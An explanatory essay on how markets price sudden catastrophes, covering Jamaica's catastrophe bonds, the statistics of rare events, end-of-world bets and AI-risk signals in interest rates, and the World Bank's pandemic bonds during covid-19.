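Catastrophe bonds are probably the best evidence that markets can price a jump. The buyer of protection, called the sponsor, is usually an insurer that wants cover for its own worst losses. It arranges for a special-purpose company, set up only for this transaction, to sell bonds to investors. The company invests the proceeds in safe assets, which serve as collateral. The sponsor pays the company a premium, and the investors' coupon is that premium plus the interest on the collateral.

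If no disaster meets the trigger before the bond matures, the investors get their principal back. If one does, the company pays some or all of the collateral to the sponsor, and the investors lose that amount. Most of these companies operate under Bermuda's rules. *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* explains that they are fully collateralized and bankruptcy-remote, so the collateral is safe if the sponsor fails. Neither side has to trade during the disaster or raise money after it.

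The investors can also bear the loss more easily than the sponsor. A hurricane that could ruin a Florida insurer may cost a pension fund a small part of its portfolio. Swiss Re, a reinsurer that also arranges such bonds, notes in *ILS market insights* (2026) that the bonds' returns have had little correlation with broader financial markets. Losses that are highly correlated among Florida's houses can be nearly independent of everything else the fund owns, so the fund needs to charge a smaller load.

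Governments can buy similar cover through the World Bank, which issues the bond itself instead of using a special-purpose company. Jamaica has done so three times. The coupon on its latest bond, which the World Bank (2026) priced in May, has three parts:

- SOFR, a benchmark interest rate for overnight loans in dollars
- a funding margin of 0.12% a year, for lending to the World Bank
- a risk margin of 6.75% a year, for bearing the hurricane risk

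The risk margin is the only part of the coupon that is a premium for hurricane risk. On the previous bond it was 7% of $150 million, so Jamaica paid $10.5 million a year and the World Bank paid the rest of the coupon, according to Artemis, a news and data service for this market.

The trigger determines what investors are pricing. Bonds use three main kinds of trigger, and Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) gives their shares of the $11.3 billion that sponsors raised in the second quarter of 2026.

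| Trigger | What decides the payout | Share of new bonds | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | The sponsor's own losses | 81% | Investors depend on how the sponsor chooses customers and settles claims |
| Industry loss index | An estimate of the whole insurance industry's losses | 15% | The sponsor may do worse than the industry |
| Parametric | A physical measurement, such as air pressure | 3% | The measurement may not match the damage |

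An indemnity trigger leaves the sponsor with little basis risk, but someone has to add up the claims before it can pay. A parametric trigger can pay within weeks because it depends only on a measurement. It is also simpler for investors to assess, since they need to know how often storms of a given strength pass a given place but not how well the roofs will hold.

### What investors charge

Investors compare bonds by their multiple, which is the spread divided by the expected loss. The spread is the part of the coupon paid for risk, and both figures are yearly percentages of principal. At a multiple of 1, the spread would equal the expected loss and include no risk load.

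Artemis reports that new bonds in the second quarter of 2026 had an average spread of 6.63%, of which 3.74 points were above expected loss. Expected loss was therefore about 2.89%, and the spread was 2.29 times that. About 44 cents of every dollar of premium covered expected losses, and the other 56 cents was risk load.

As in the earlier table, rarer events tend to have higher multiples. The riskiest class of notes in the quarter had an expected loss of 13.09% and a spread of 26%, a multiple of about 2. The safest had an expected loss of 0.13%. If it paid at least 1.95%, the lowest spread of any class that quarter, its multiple was at least 15. The simple formula assumes a flat load of 3 points, so it doesn't fit perfectly: the riskiest notes carried a load of nearly 13. Investors seem to charge for the chance of loss as well as for the use of their money.

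The multiple also changes with the supply of capital. In the second quarter of 2023, the first to follow a full renewal season after Hurricane Ian's losses in Florida, it was 4.82, more than twice the 2026 figure. Investors have since brought in more money. Sponsors issued a record $25.6 billion of bonds in 2025 and another $22 billion in 2026 by late November, when the market stood at $67.6 billion, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*. Spreads fell in October to their lowest level since 2017 (Evans, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*, 2026) and fell further in November before rising slightly in the last week (Evans, *Cat bond risk spreads fall further in November*, 2026).

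Jamaica's three bonds show how much the price can change while the estimated risk stays the same. The terms come from the World Bank's *Case Study Jamaica Cat Bond*, Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2024* and the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026).

| Year | Cover | Yearly chance of any payout | Expected loss | Risk margin | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $185 million | 2.37% | 1.52% | 4.40% | 2.9 |
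| 2024 | $150 million | 2.34% | 1.50% | 7.00% | 4.7 |
| 2026 | $200 million | 3.86% | 2.48% | 6.75% | 2.7 |

Between 2021 and 2024, the modeled risk hardly changed, but bond investors charged 59% more per dollar of cover. Treating the margin as a probability would have wrongly suggested that severe hurricanes had become much more common. Expected losses made up only $2.25 million of the 2024 bond's $10.5 million yearly premium. The ratio of premium to expected losses was lower in 2026, even though investors in the 2024 bond had just lost all their money.

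### Beryl and Melissa

The 2024 bond faced two hurricanes in its first eighteen months. Its trigger divided Jamaica and the surrounding sea into boxes, each with a threshold for a storm's central pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. If a storm's pressure was low enough when it entered a box, the bond would pay out at least 30% of the principal, rising to 100% for the most intense storms.

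Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in July 2024. The government declared the whole country a disaster area, but the storm's pressure was not low enough to trigger a payout from Jamaica's catastrophe bond, as Fortune reported in *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024). Meenan, in *Hurricane Beryl*, calculates that the bond would have paid at least $45 million if the storm had tracked 15 kilometers further north, or if its pressure had been 10 millibars lower. A slightly stronger storm would have done somewhat more damage, but the payout would have jumped from nothing to at least $45 million.

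CVF-V20, a group of countries vulnerable to climate change, saw a flaw in the cat bond's design and argued in *World Bank should course-correct for more flexible cat bond trigger conditions* (2024) for terms under which the bond would pay out more readily. An actuary named You also presents Hurricane Beryl as a case of basis risk.

Meenan disagrees. Jamaica bought the bond for severe storms expected about once in 42 years, while Beryl was roughly the fifth most costly storm in 25 years relative to the size of the economy. Meenan estimates the government's costs at $85 million to $200 million. Jamaica could draw on a $26.9 million payout from a Caribbean insurance pool, its own contingency funds and a $207 million line of credit. The finance ministry had also said that it didn't expect every storm to trigger every instrument.

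Meenan has the better argument about the terms Jamaica chose. Basis risk depends on which losses the buyer wanted to cover, and Jamaica had arranged other money for storms like Beryl. Meenan acknowledges that five storms are too few to establish how rare Beryl's damage was, but the estimate would have to be far off for a storm rated 1-in-5-year to be a 1-in-42-year one. More flexible terms would also have cost more, because a bond that pays more often has a higher expected loss. The critics are right that the threshold can produce very different payouts for similar storms.

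Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, with a central pressure of 892 millibars at landfall. A modeling firm checked the storm's pressure and path against the payout terms, and within ten days the World Bank (2025) confirmed a full payout of $150 million. Jamaica also received nearly $92 million from the Caribbean pool, according to the World Bank's *Jamaica preparedness delivers after devastating hurricane* (2025). The trigger worked as intended, but even a full payout can cover only a small part of a hurricane's cost. Hurricane Gilbert cost Jamaica an estimated $2.3 billion (in 2020 dollars) in 1988, and $150 million would have paid for less than 7% of that.

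### Why hurricanes can be priced

Storms like Melissa are too rare to estimate their frequency by counting them. At the 2024 bond's modeled rate of 2.34% a year, Jamaica would expect fewer than two qualifying storms in 74 years. The actual count could easily be from zero to four, so an investor who relied on it might put the annual risk at zero or at more than twice the modeled rate.

Ordinary hurricanes provide much more evidence. CVF-V20 counts 23 that hit Jamaica from 1950 to 2023, or about one every three years. If they arrive independently, the statistical error in that rate is about 21%. The modeler must also estimate what share of hurricanes would be severe enough to trigger the bond. With a 2.34% annual chance of triggering, that share is roughly one in thirteen. Data from storms elsewhere in the Atlantic help with this estimate, and so does physics, because the heat available from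 the sea limits how far a storm's pressure can fall.

Modelers use catastrophe models to estimate a bond's expected loss, which is its average yearly payout. They simulate many thousands of years of storms, with tracks and pressures that match the historical record, and check each storm against the bond's terms. For an indemnity bond, they also have to estimate the wind at each insured building, the damage it would do and the share the insurer would pay. Each of these steps uses data from weaker storms, because a wind that removes tiles from one roof helps engineers estimate what a stronger wind would do to another.

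These estimates are far from exact. A different firm modeled Jamaica's 2026 bond, so the rise in expected loss to 2.48% might reflect the new model, different terms or both. Past losses can also be a poor guide when exposure changes. According to figures from the modeling firm Verisk in the Artemis report, yearly insured losses from severe thunderstorms in the United States grew from about $4 billion in 1998–2005 to over $40 billion in 2021–2025, mainly because more property stood in their path and repairs cost more. Thunderstorms are frequent enough for insurers to notice such a change within a few years, but for a once-a-century event they would have to estimate it with a model.

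### How little a quiet record says

In 2026 the Atlantic had its quietest hurricane season since 1983, as Willard reports in *Cat bond issuance can reach $25bn in 2026* (2026). The cause was a strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that tends to suppress Atlantic hurricanes. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) describes a below-average year for losses as "a favorable draw, not a change in the risk landscape". Verisk sells catastrophe models, so it has an interest in persuading insurers not to rely on recent experience, but the arithmetic supports its claim.

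Suppose a disaster has a yearly chance of either 1% or 2%, and nobody knows which. A year without the disaster has a probability of 0.99 in the first case and 0.98 in the second, so it favors the lower rate by only 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01 to 1. After n such years the ratio is

(0.99/0.98)ⁿ.

Ten years without a disaster are 1.1 times as likely if the annual risk is 1% as if it is 2%, and a hundred such years are 2.8 times as likely. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 takes ln 20 / ln(0.99/0.98), or about 295 years. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% to the same standard takes about 3,000 years. A single disaster is twice as likely at 2% as at 1%, and offsetting that evidence takes about 68 more quiet years.

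A related calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a run of trials with no failures. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so statisticians treat 3/n as an upper bound with 95% confidence. Three hundred clean trials bound the failure rate at about 1%, and 3,000 at about 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone cannot show that.

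Relying on a clean record alone therefore raises the premium. After 74 years without a disaster, the bound is about 4%. A cautious seller with no other evidence might charge for a 4% risk, which comes to 6.8 cents per dollar of cover under the earlier formula. A seller with a trusted model that puts the risk at 1% would charge 3.9 cents.

Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and the rate is constant, neither of which is safe to assume over 295 years, because the climate and the buildings would change. Fire insurers avoid this problem because 10,000 independent houses produce 10,000 house-years of data a year, or 295 in about eleven days. If one event would destroy all the houses together, the same 10,000 houses supply only one trial a year.

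### Sudden risks at different prices

Bonds on cyberattacks have higher multiples than bonds on property catastrophes such as hurricanes. Both risks are sudden, so the difference suggests that suddenness isn't what makes a risk hard to price. The insurer Beazley paid multiples of 10.5 to 11.3 on its 2024 cyber bonds and 5.1 to 8.5 on its latest ones, while property catastrophe bonds averaged 2.97 in 2025, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best in Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*.

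AM Best attributes some of the difference to a premium for novelty, and says the recent decline may be due more to sponsors' openness with investors about their modeling, pricing and exposure. The comparison probably overstates the novelty premium, because it does not adjust for expected loss and safer bonds have higher multiples anyway. Multiples on property bonds have also fallen recently, so part of the decline in cyber may be unrelated to novelty.

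Investors also charge more when a sponsor is unfamiliar, although this doesn't make a hurricane any more sudden. Insurers and governments that issued their first catastrophe bond in the first half of 2026 paid multiples 38% higher on average, which Artemis attributes to their lack of a track record.

Pricing therefore depends mainly on data and on a model that both sides trust. Large, correlated losses make cover expensive, as with the $6,000 load on each house, but sellers can still calculate what to charge. Without data or a trusted model, they cannot estimate the expected loss, so they cannot tell whether a high price is too high or far too low. Suddenness makes pricing harder indirectly, because a jump risk produces no partial losses to learn from. Smaller events of the same kind can provide the missing data, as ordinary hurricanes do for the worst ones.

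Investors sometimes accept less historical data, as they did with the World Bank's pandemic bonds in 2017. Some writers have proposed a catastrophe bond on AI. Investors in one would have to decide which smaller incidents, if any, are evidence about the risk of a large one.

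## Events after which no one can collect

Investors can value a hurricane bond because money is still useful after a hurricane. Suppose instead that a contract pays $1 if civilization collapses, and its holder thinks the chance of that is 10%. Let k be the value of a dollar to the holder after the collapse, as a fraction of its value now. The contract is then worth 0.10k, which is 10 cents if k is 1 and 1 cent if k is 0.1. If money would buy nothing after the collapse, k is zero and the contract is worth nothing to the holder, even if they think the chance of collapse is 90%.

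Prices often differ from probabilities because a disaster changes the value of money. A trader can correct for that by knowing k, the value of a dollar after the disaster relative to its value otherwise. When k is zero, no correction is possible, since every probability gives the same price. Full collateral doesn't help either, because although the dollar might still be in the account, nobody would be left to spend it.

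A contract that pays $1 if the world survives should cost the same as an ordinary government bond that pays $1 on the same date, whatever the chance of extinction, because the bond also pays only if the world survives. If S is the chance of survival, the price of each is S times its value given survival, so S cancels when a trader compares them. The same is true of any two claims that pay on the same date. To learn anything about S, a trader has to compare money later with money now.

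### Paying the pessimist first

The usual way to bet on the end of the world is to pay the pessimist at the start. The pessimist spends the money and repays a larger sum if the world is still there at the end of the bet. *Betting on bad futures* recounts that the economist Garett Jones suggested this arrangement in 2012.

Bryan Caplan, another economist, made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world by January 1, 2030 (Caplan 2017). Under the bet's terms, the world has ended only if no biological humans remain on the Earth's surface, so Yudkowsky would owe the money even after a disaster that killed almost everyone.

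Yudkowsky and Caplan can both borrow and save elsewhere, so the bet has to be compared with other uses of their money. Doubling money in 13 years is a real (after-inflation) return of about 5.5% a year, and Caplan describes the bet as mainly a prediction that real interest rates will stay below that. Extinction would wipe out his other investments as well, so its probability doesn't affect which of them is best. If neither man could borrow or save elsewhere, and both valued a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar in 2017, the bet would favor Yudkowsky when the chance of extinction was above 50% and Caplan when it was below.

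The economist Scott Sumner made the same point about the borrower in a comment on Caplan's post, asking whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. A pessimist who can borrow at 3% should prefer that loan to Caplan's, however likely extinction is.

The terms also don't separate the risk of extinction from the risk of default. If Caplan thought extinction impossible but saw a 20% chance that Yudkowsky would not pay, he would expect $160 back, or about 3.7% a year. He would expect the same if he thought default impossible but saw a 20% chance of extinction. Collateral would remove the risk of default, but then Yudkowsky couldn't spend the money before extinction, and letting him do so was the purpose of paying him early.

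Also, $100 is very little money. Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he wanted Caplan to bet that the world would survive. He added that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance".

Caplan has since repeated the bet on much worse terms for the pessimist. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that he paid Greg Colburn $250 in return for $500, again adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. That is a real return of more than 19% a year over less than four years. Colburn may think extinction very likely, or he may value the publicity. Caplan also asks why pessimists don't borrow heavily to enjoy their last years.

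One answer is that most of them think they will probably have to repay. Take someone with the same income in two periods, who can borrow at no interest and puts the chance of extinction between the periods at q. If each extra dollar matters less the more the person spends, in the way that a logarithm flattens, the best amount to borrow as a share of one period's income is

b = q / (2 − q).

The person borrows about 5% of a period's income when the chance of extinction is 10%, and a third when it is 50%. Someone who takes a 10% risk entirely seriously would therefore spend much like everyone else.

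### What expected extinction should do to interest rates

Small changes in borrowing could still affect interest rates if enough people made them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of powerful AI should raise long-term real rates whether people expect it to go well or badly. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save. So do people who expect to be far richer, because an extra dollar will matter less to them. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract their savings.

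The argument uses a standard condition for saving, known as the Euler equation:

1 = βδ × E[u′(C₁)/u′(C₀)] × (1 + r).

Here u′(C₀) is the value of an extra dollar of consumption this year and u′(C₁) is its value next year. A saver gives up a dollar now and gets 1 + r back, where r is the real interest rate. The saver discounts that return by β for impatience and by δ, the chance of being alive to spend it. When people are saving as much as they want, the value of the dollar they give up equals the discounted value of the return. If δ falls and nothing else changes, r has to rise.

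With steady growth and no other uncertainty, the condition becomes approximately

r = ρ + h + g/σ,

where ρ is the rate of impatience, h is the yearly hazard rate of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move consumption between years. Chow and his co-authors fold h into ρ. In their example, with σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

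The risk of extinction has a much smaller effect unless it is extreme. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is a hazard rate of about 1.05% a year, so it adds about one percentage point to r. The same 10% spread over thirty years adds about a third of a point.

The evidence that expectations affect real interest rates is also better for growth than for extinction. Using forecasts from many countries, Chow and colleagues find that real rates are 0.2 to 1 point higher when expected growth is one point higher, although growth explains only a small part of the movement in rates. For extinction, they rely mostly on how individuals respond to their own chances of dying. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives, and Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These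 results support the idea that people put less aside for the future when they expect to die sooner, but a person with Huntington's still expects heirs and banks to survive, which they would not in an extinction.

In a forum post earlier in 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of such AI within ten years. Critics gave several reasons why rates could stay low even if such AI were coming. *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* objects that growth might not make an extra dollar less valuable, for instance if AI gave people new things to buy or longer lives to pay for. This objection applies only to the half of the argument about growth.

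Inequality could also affect interest rates. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero, because the gains go largely to people who own risky assets and those who live on wages want safe bonds. In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), rates instead rise as people compete for a share of future AI wealth. Whether rates rise or fall evidently depends on who gains from AI and who buys the bonds.

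Well-informed traders also cannot be relied on to correct the price. A fund that feared extinction could bet against long-term bonds. If real rates rose from 2% to 3%, a 20-year bond that makes a single payment at the end would lose about 18% of its value. But the fund profits only if other investors come to share its fear while there is still time to spend the money. If extinction arrives suddenly, with no warning that others take seriously, the fund earns nothing even though it was right. Interest rates then depend on whether millions of ordinary savers are worried enough to change their plans.

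### Bond yields around AI releases

Major AI model releases give investors news about the technology, so economists can study how bond yields move around them. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) first examined releases from 2023 and 2024, and later covered 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds, which track real rates, also fell.

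To test whether the fall in yields could be luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. In a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the fall was larger than chance would easily produce, even after a correction for testing many bonds at once. In a 30-day window, it did not pass that stricter test. They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a site where people forecast future events. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around the dates of 17 releases, and most of the fall in yields came around those dates. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

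Yields fell when AI seemed to be arriving sooner, the reverse of what Chow's group predicted. In a simple version of their model, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall, the average release would have to lower expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 percentage points. It could explain the whole fall only if investors had first put the yearly chance at 2.9% or more, which is more than 40% over twenty years, and then become less worried as AI improved, which is hard to believe.

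Andrews and Farboodi test the same explanation more cleanly by comparing the price of an ordinary government bond with that of an inflation-protected one that pays on the same date. The chance of survival cancels out of the ratio of the two prices, so a change in that chance alone would not change the ratio. The ratio changed for bonds of nine years and longer, so something else must have changed as well, perhaps expected inflation.

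Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, argue that long windows let in unrelated news, so they look for the pattern in three-day windows around each of 26 release dates. They study the natural rate of interest, roughly the real rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. Their four estimates of it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points across these windows. The rate rose outside them and ended up about a point higher than in 2020, and neither government borrowing nor AI news accounts for most of that rise. This largely unexplained rise is about as large as the effect of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade.

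Yields may also depend on whether an AI model is open or closed. Andrews and Farboodi report that Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fall around releases of models that developers keep to themselves and rise around those of models that anyone can download. Investors might think open models are better for growth, or more dangerous, and either belief would raise yields.

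### Disbelief, inattention or a poor test

When the first results came out, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No". Andrews and Farboodi now conclude nearly the opposite, that investors take transformative AI seriously, because news about it moves the price of assets that have no direct connection to AI. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue that good news about AI could lower Treasury yields because faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending, which makes government debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth, fully priced in, would lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi reply that the cost of insuring against an American default hardly moved around the AI releases, which counts against this explanation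 without ruling it out.

Simple inattention doesn't explain the release data well, since someone is evidently trading on the news. Large technology companies also take AI seriously. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest in America spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. But a company earns those profits only if the world survives, so its spending reflects what it expects from AI if things go well. Investors could likewise follow every release closely without considering extinction.

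The level of interest rates is a little more informative. In May 2026 investors expected a real rate of about 2% for the period five to ten years ahead, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh* (2026). In the example from Chow's group, impatience and ordinary growth account for all of that. Savers as a whole are probably not acting on a 10% yearly chance of extinction, which would be difficult to reconcile with a 2% rate. They could easily be acting on a 1% yearly chance if something else offset its effect. Interest rates can't show whether savers are acting on risks of that size, so people turn to surveys of experts instead.

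### Disasters that people survive

The offsetting force could be fear of a different disaster. People who fear a severe disaster but expect to survive it will pay extra for a bond that still pays out, as buyers of insurance do, and this lowers interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi separate this case from extinction because fear of extinction raises rates.

Suppose each year carries a 1% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of a disaster that halves everyone's consumption. With the logarithmic preferences used earlier, a dollar is worth twice as much when consumption halves, and nothing after extinction. The average value of next year's dollar is then

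0.98 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.01 × 0 = 1,

exactly what it would be if neither danger existed. The interest rate doesn't change, although people expect a catastrophe of one kind or the other about once in fifty years.

Claims that pay out in a disaster can therefore be worth buying if the disaster is survivable. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote apart from its preface, models investors who fear that AI will take away much of their income. These investors pay a premium for AI stocks as a hedge. The hedge works if the investors are alive and the companies still honor shareholders' claims, but an AI takeover might prevent that.

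The value of such a claim also depends on whether the payer can meet its debts after the event. A $1 contract is worth q × k × s, where q is the chance of the event, k is the value of a dollar afterwards relative to its value now, and s is the fraction of its debts the payer can meet. With a 10% chance and money worth twice as much afterwards, the contract is worth 20 cents if the payer can meet all its debts and 6 cents if it can meet only 30% of them. If a cyberattack shut down a country's power for a month, the victims would badly need money. A fund abroad that had set the money aside could pay them, but a local insurer that had made the same promise to every business in the country probably could not.

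## Pandemic insurance: when the money arrives

In 2017 the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which promised cash to the world's poorest countries during large outbreaks. Distant investors had put the money aside before any disaster. When covid-19 arrived, people badly needed that money, but the facility's insurance took more than fifteen weeks to trigger, and the payout took more than five further months to reach all the recipients.

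### Bonds, swaps and a cash window

The idea came out of the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 and killed more than 11,000 people, while governments and aid agencies were slow to send help. The facility had a cash window, which held donors' money for a steering body to spend at its discretion, and an insurance window, which offered up to $425 million of cover. Of that cover, $320 million was in catastrophe bonds and $105 million was in swaps, under which insurers took on the same risk for a premium without buying a bond. Rich donor countries and the World Bank's fund for poor countries paid the premiums.

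Investors could choose between two classes of risk. The terms below come from the World Bank (2017), its *Fact Sheet* (2020) and Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Diseases | New influenza strains, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and its relatives, three other fevers |
| Largest payout for a coronavirus | 16.67% | 100% |
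| Modeled yearly chance of any payout | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Modeled expected loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Risk margin | 6.9% | 11.5% |

The multiples were about 1.9 and 1.5, lower than the average for new catastrophe bonds in the spring of 2026. Based on the model's estimate of the risk, investors charged no extra for novelty, although nobody had sold such a bond before. They may have trusted the model, or they may have thought it overestimated the risk, in which case the cover was more expensive than the multiples suggest. They offered to buy three times as much as the World Bank was selling.

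### Seven conditions

The insurance window paid only if an outbreak met seven conditions at the same time. For a coronavirus, the World Bank groups them into four tests:

- **Size.** There had to be at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries that borrow from the World Bank. At least 12 weeks also had to have passed since the outbreak began.
- **Confirmation.** Confirmed cases had to exceed 20% of the total.
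- **Spread.** More than one country had to have recorded at least 20 deaths.
- **Growth.** Cases in the borrowing countries had to be growing exponentially, in the judgment of AIR Worldwide, the firm that had modeled the bonds.

Each growth calculation needed two weeks of data and a few days of analysis, so the earliest possible payout came more than 14 weeks into an outbreak. Yet Alloway (2020), in *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped*, recounts that Kim, then the World Bank's president, told an audience in 2017 that cash would go out with the first case of Ebola. That could only have been true of the cash window. Euromoney's *Saving the world, one bond at a time* reports the World Bank's own estimate that the facility could have raised about $100 million by July 2014, a few months after the first reports of Ebola.

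The growth test caused much of the delay. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, points out that early case counts are erratic, so the designers may have chosen 12 weeks to get a steadier picture. The test also ruled out some payouts, which made the cover cheaper. Olga Jonas, an economist who spent more than three decades at the World Bank, told Alloway that the triggers "had to be late" and convoluted to make a payout less likely. Meenan doubts that investors asked for the growth test, because it made the bonds harder to understand and gave them an excuse to charge more. The negotiations were private, so it remains unclear who wanted the test.

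### Ebola, then covid-19

The insurance window's first serious test was an Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018. By June 2019 it had killed almost 1,400 people, enough for a payout of 60% of class B, or $90 million including the swaps. But the contract also required 20 deaths in a second country. When the toll in Congo had passed 1,800, neighboring Uganda had recorded two deaths, according to Strohecker. The outbreak eventually killed almost 2,300 people, and the insurance window paid nothing. The cash window paid $50 million, having already paid $11.4 million for a smaller outbreak in 2018.

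In *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025) reply to critics that the designers meant the insurance for epidemics in several countries, so the debate should be about that choice rather than the details of the trigger. This is fair to the designers but less reassuring for Congo, where a disease can spread a thousand kilometers without crossing a border.

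Covid-19 crossed borders almost immediately, and the payout still took months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2019 | The outbreak officially begins, under the bonds' terms |
| March 2, 2020 | Some traders bid only 5 cents on the dollar for class B bonds |
| March 23 | The 12-week wait ends |
| April 9 | AIR reports that the growth test has failed |
| April 17 | AIR reports that the test has now been met, as of March 31 |
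| April 27 | The steering body divides $195.84 million among 64 countries |
| September 30 | The last of the money has reached the recipients |

The bids of March 2 show that some investors had written off their money more than six weeks before anyone could spend it. Covid-19 had killed more than 100,000 people by the time AIR's first report made the news, as Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank* noted. Artemis suggests that China may explain the failed test. China borrows from the World Bank, so its cases counted, and its success in stopping the virus could have held down the growth rate for the whole group. Countries where covid-19 was just starting to spread would then have waited longer for the money.

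The payout was all $150 million of class B and 16.67% of the $275 million in class A, the maximum for a coronavirus. The World Bank notes in its defense that the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world's total, when the outbreak met the last condition. Meenan answers that those cases came from 59 countries, so the signs of a widespread crisis were already clear. Also, few of those countries could test many people.

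### What twelve weeks cost

The contract turned a gradual risk into a yes-or-no test that an outbreak could pass only once it was large. If cases double every d weeks, an outbreak that starts with C₀ cases has

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/d)

cases after t weeks. Suppose health workers find 50 cases, and that tracing contacts, isolating patients and protecting staff costs $10,000 per case. Stopping the outbreak at once would cost $500,000. After a 12-week wait it would cost much more.

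| Doubling time | Growth in 12 weeks | Cases | Cost of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 16-fold | 800 | $8 million |
| 2 weeks | 64-fold | 3,200 | $32 million |
| 1 week | 4,096-fold | 204,800 | $2 billion |

If an outbreak doubles every week, $195.84 million would be enough to stop it only if the money arrived by about the middle of the ninth week. By week 12, that amount would cover less than a tenth of the cost.

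The example is fairly close to what happened with Ebola, although real outbreaks don't grow at a fixed rate for long, because people change their behavior, and the cost per case varies. According to World Health Organization (WHO) estimates quoted in the Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly*, an effective response would have cost $5 million in the first month of the 2014 outbreak, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that. On average, the cost doubled about every two and a half weeks, or grew roughly 25-fold in 12 weeks. Clarke (2020), in *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*, cites evidence that responding a month sooner could have prevented more than half of Sierra Leone's cases.

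Pandemic insurance can limit losses by helping to contain an outbreak, or compensate for losses that have already happened. Money for containment loses value quickly as the outbreak grows. Compensation is less sensitive to delay, because the loss it covers is already fixed. A restaurant that loses $50,000 of trade may need the money before its rent is due, but a 12-week delay doesn't multiply the original loss. The World Bank advertised its facility as a way to contain outbreaks, but gave the insurance window a trigger better suited to compensation.

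The late money was still useful. Countries spent it on protective equipment, tests, oxygen and hospital beds, and Madhav and colleagues argue that it should be judged by whether it added to the other help available. A lawyer quoted by Alloway thinks that the disappointment came from how pandemic bonds were marketed, and that they could return as a source of longer-term funding.

### Whether the insurance was worth buying

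The donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and the insurance paid out $195.84 million, so in hindsight they came out ahead. The Center for Global Development compares this to winning a lottery, and a win doesn't show that the ticket was a good bet. If the swaps cost the same as the bonds, the modeled losses come to about $21 million a year and the premiums to $36 million, so buyers could expect to get back about 59 cents per dollar of premium.

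People accept such terms when a loss would otherwise ruin them, but the World Bank did not face ruin. The Center for Global Development found that the Bank's yearly payments to countries had changed by more than the full value of the insurance in eight of the previous nine years. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, said buying this cover was "like me insuring my toaster." Jonas adds that a government able to borrow should do that before buying insurance, because borrowing is cheaper.

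A strong borrower can also get around a late trigger by sending its own money on the first day and keeping the insurance payout when it comes. In 2020 the World Bank committed billions of dollars to poor countries before the bonds paid. But under this arrangement the insurance protects the World Bank's budget, which hardly needs protecting, and the countries depend on the World Bank's decision to act.

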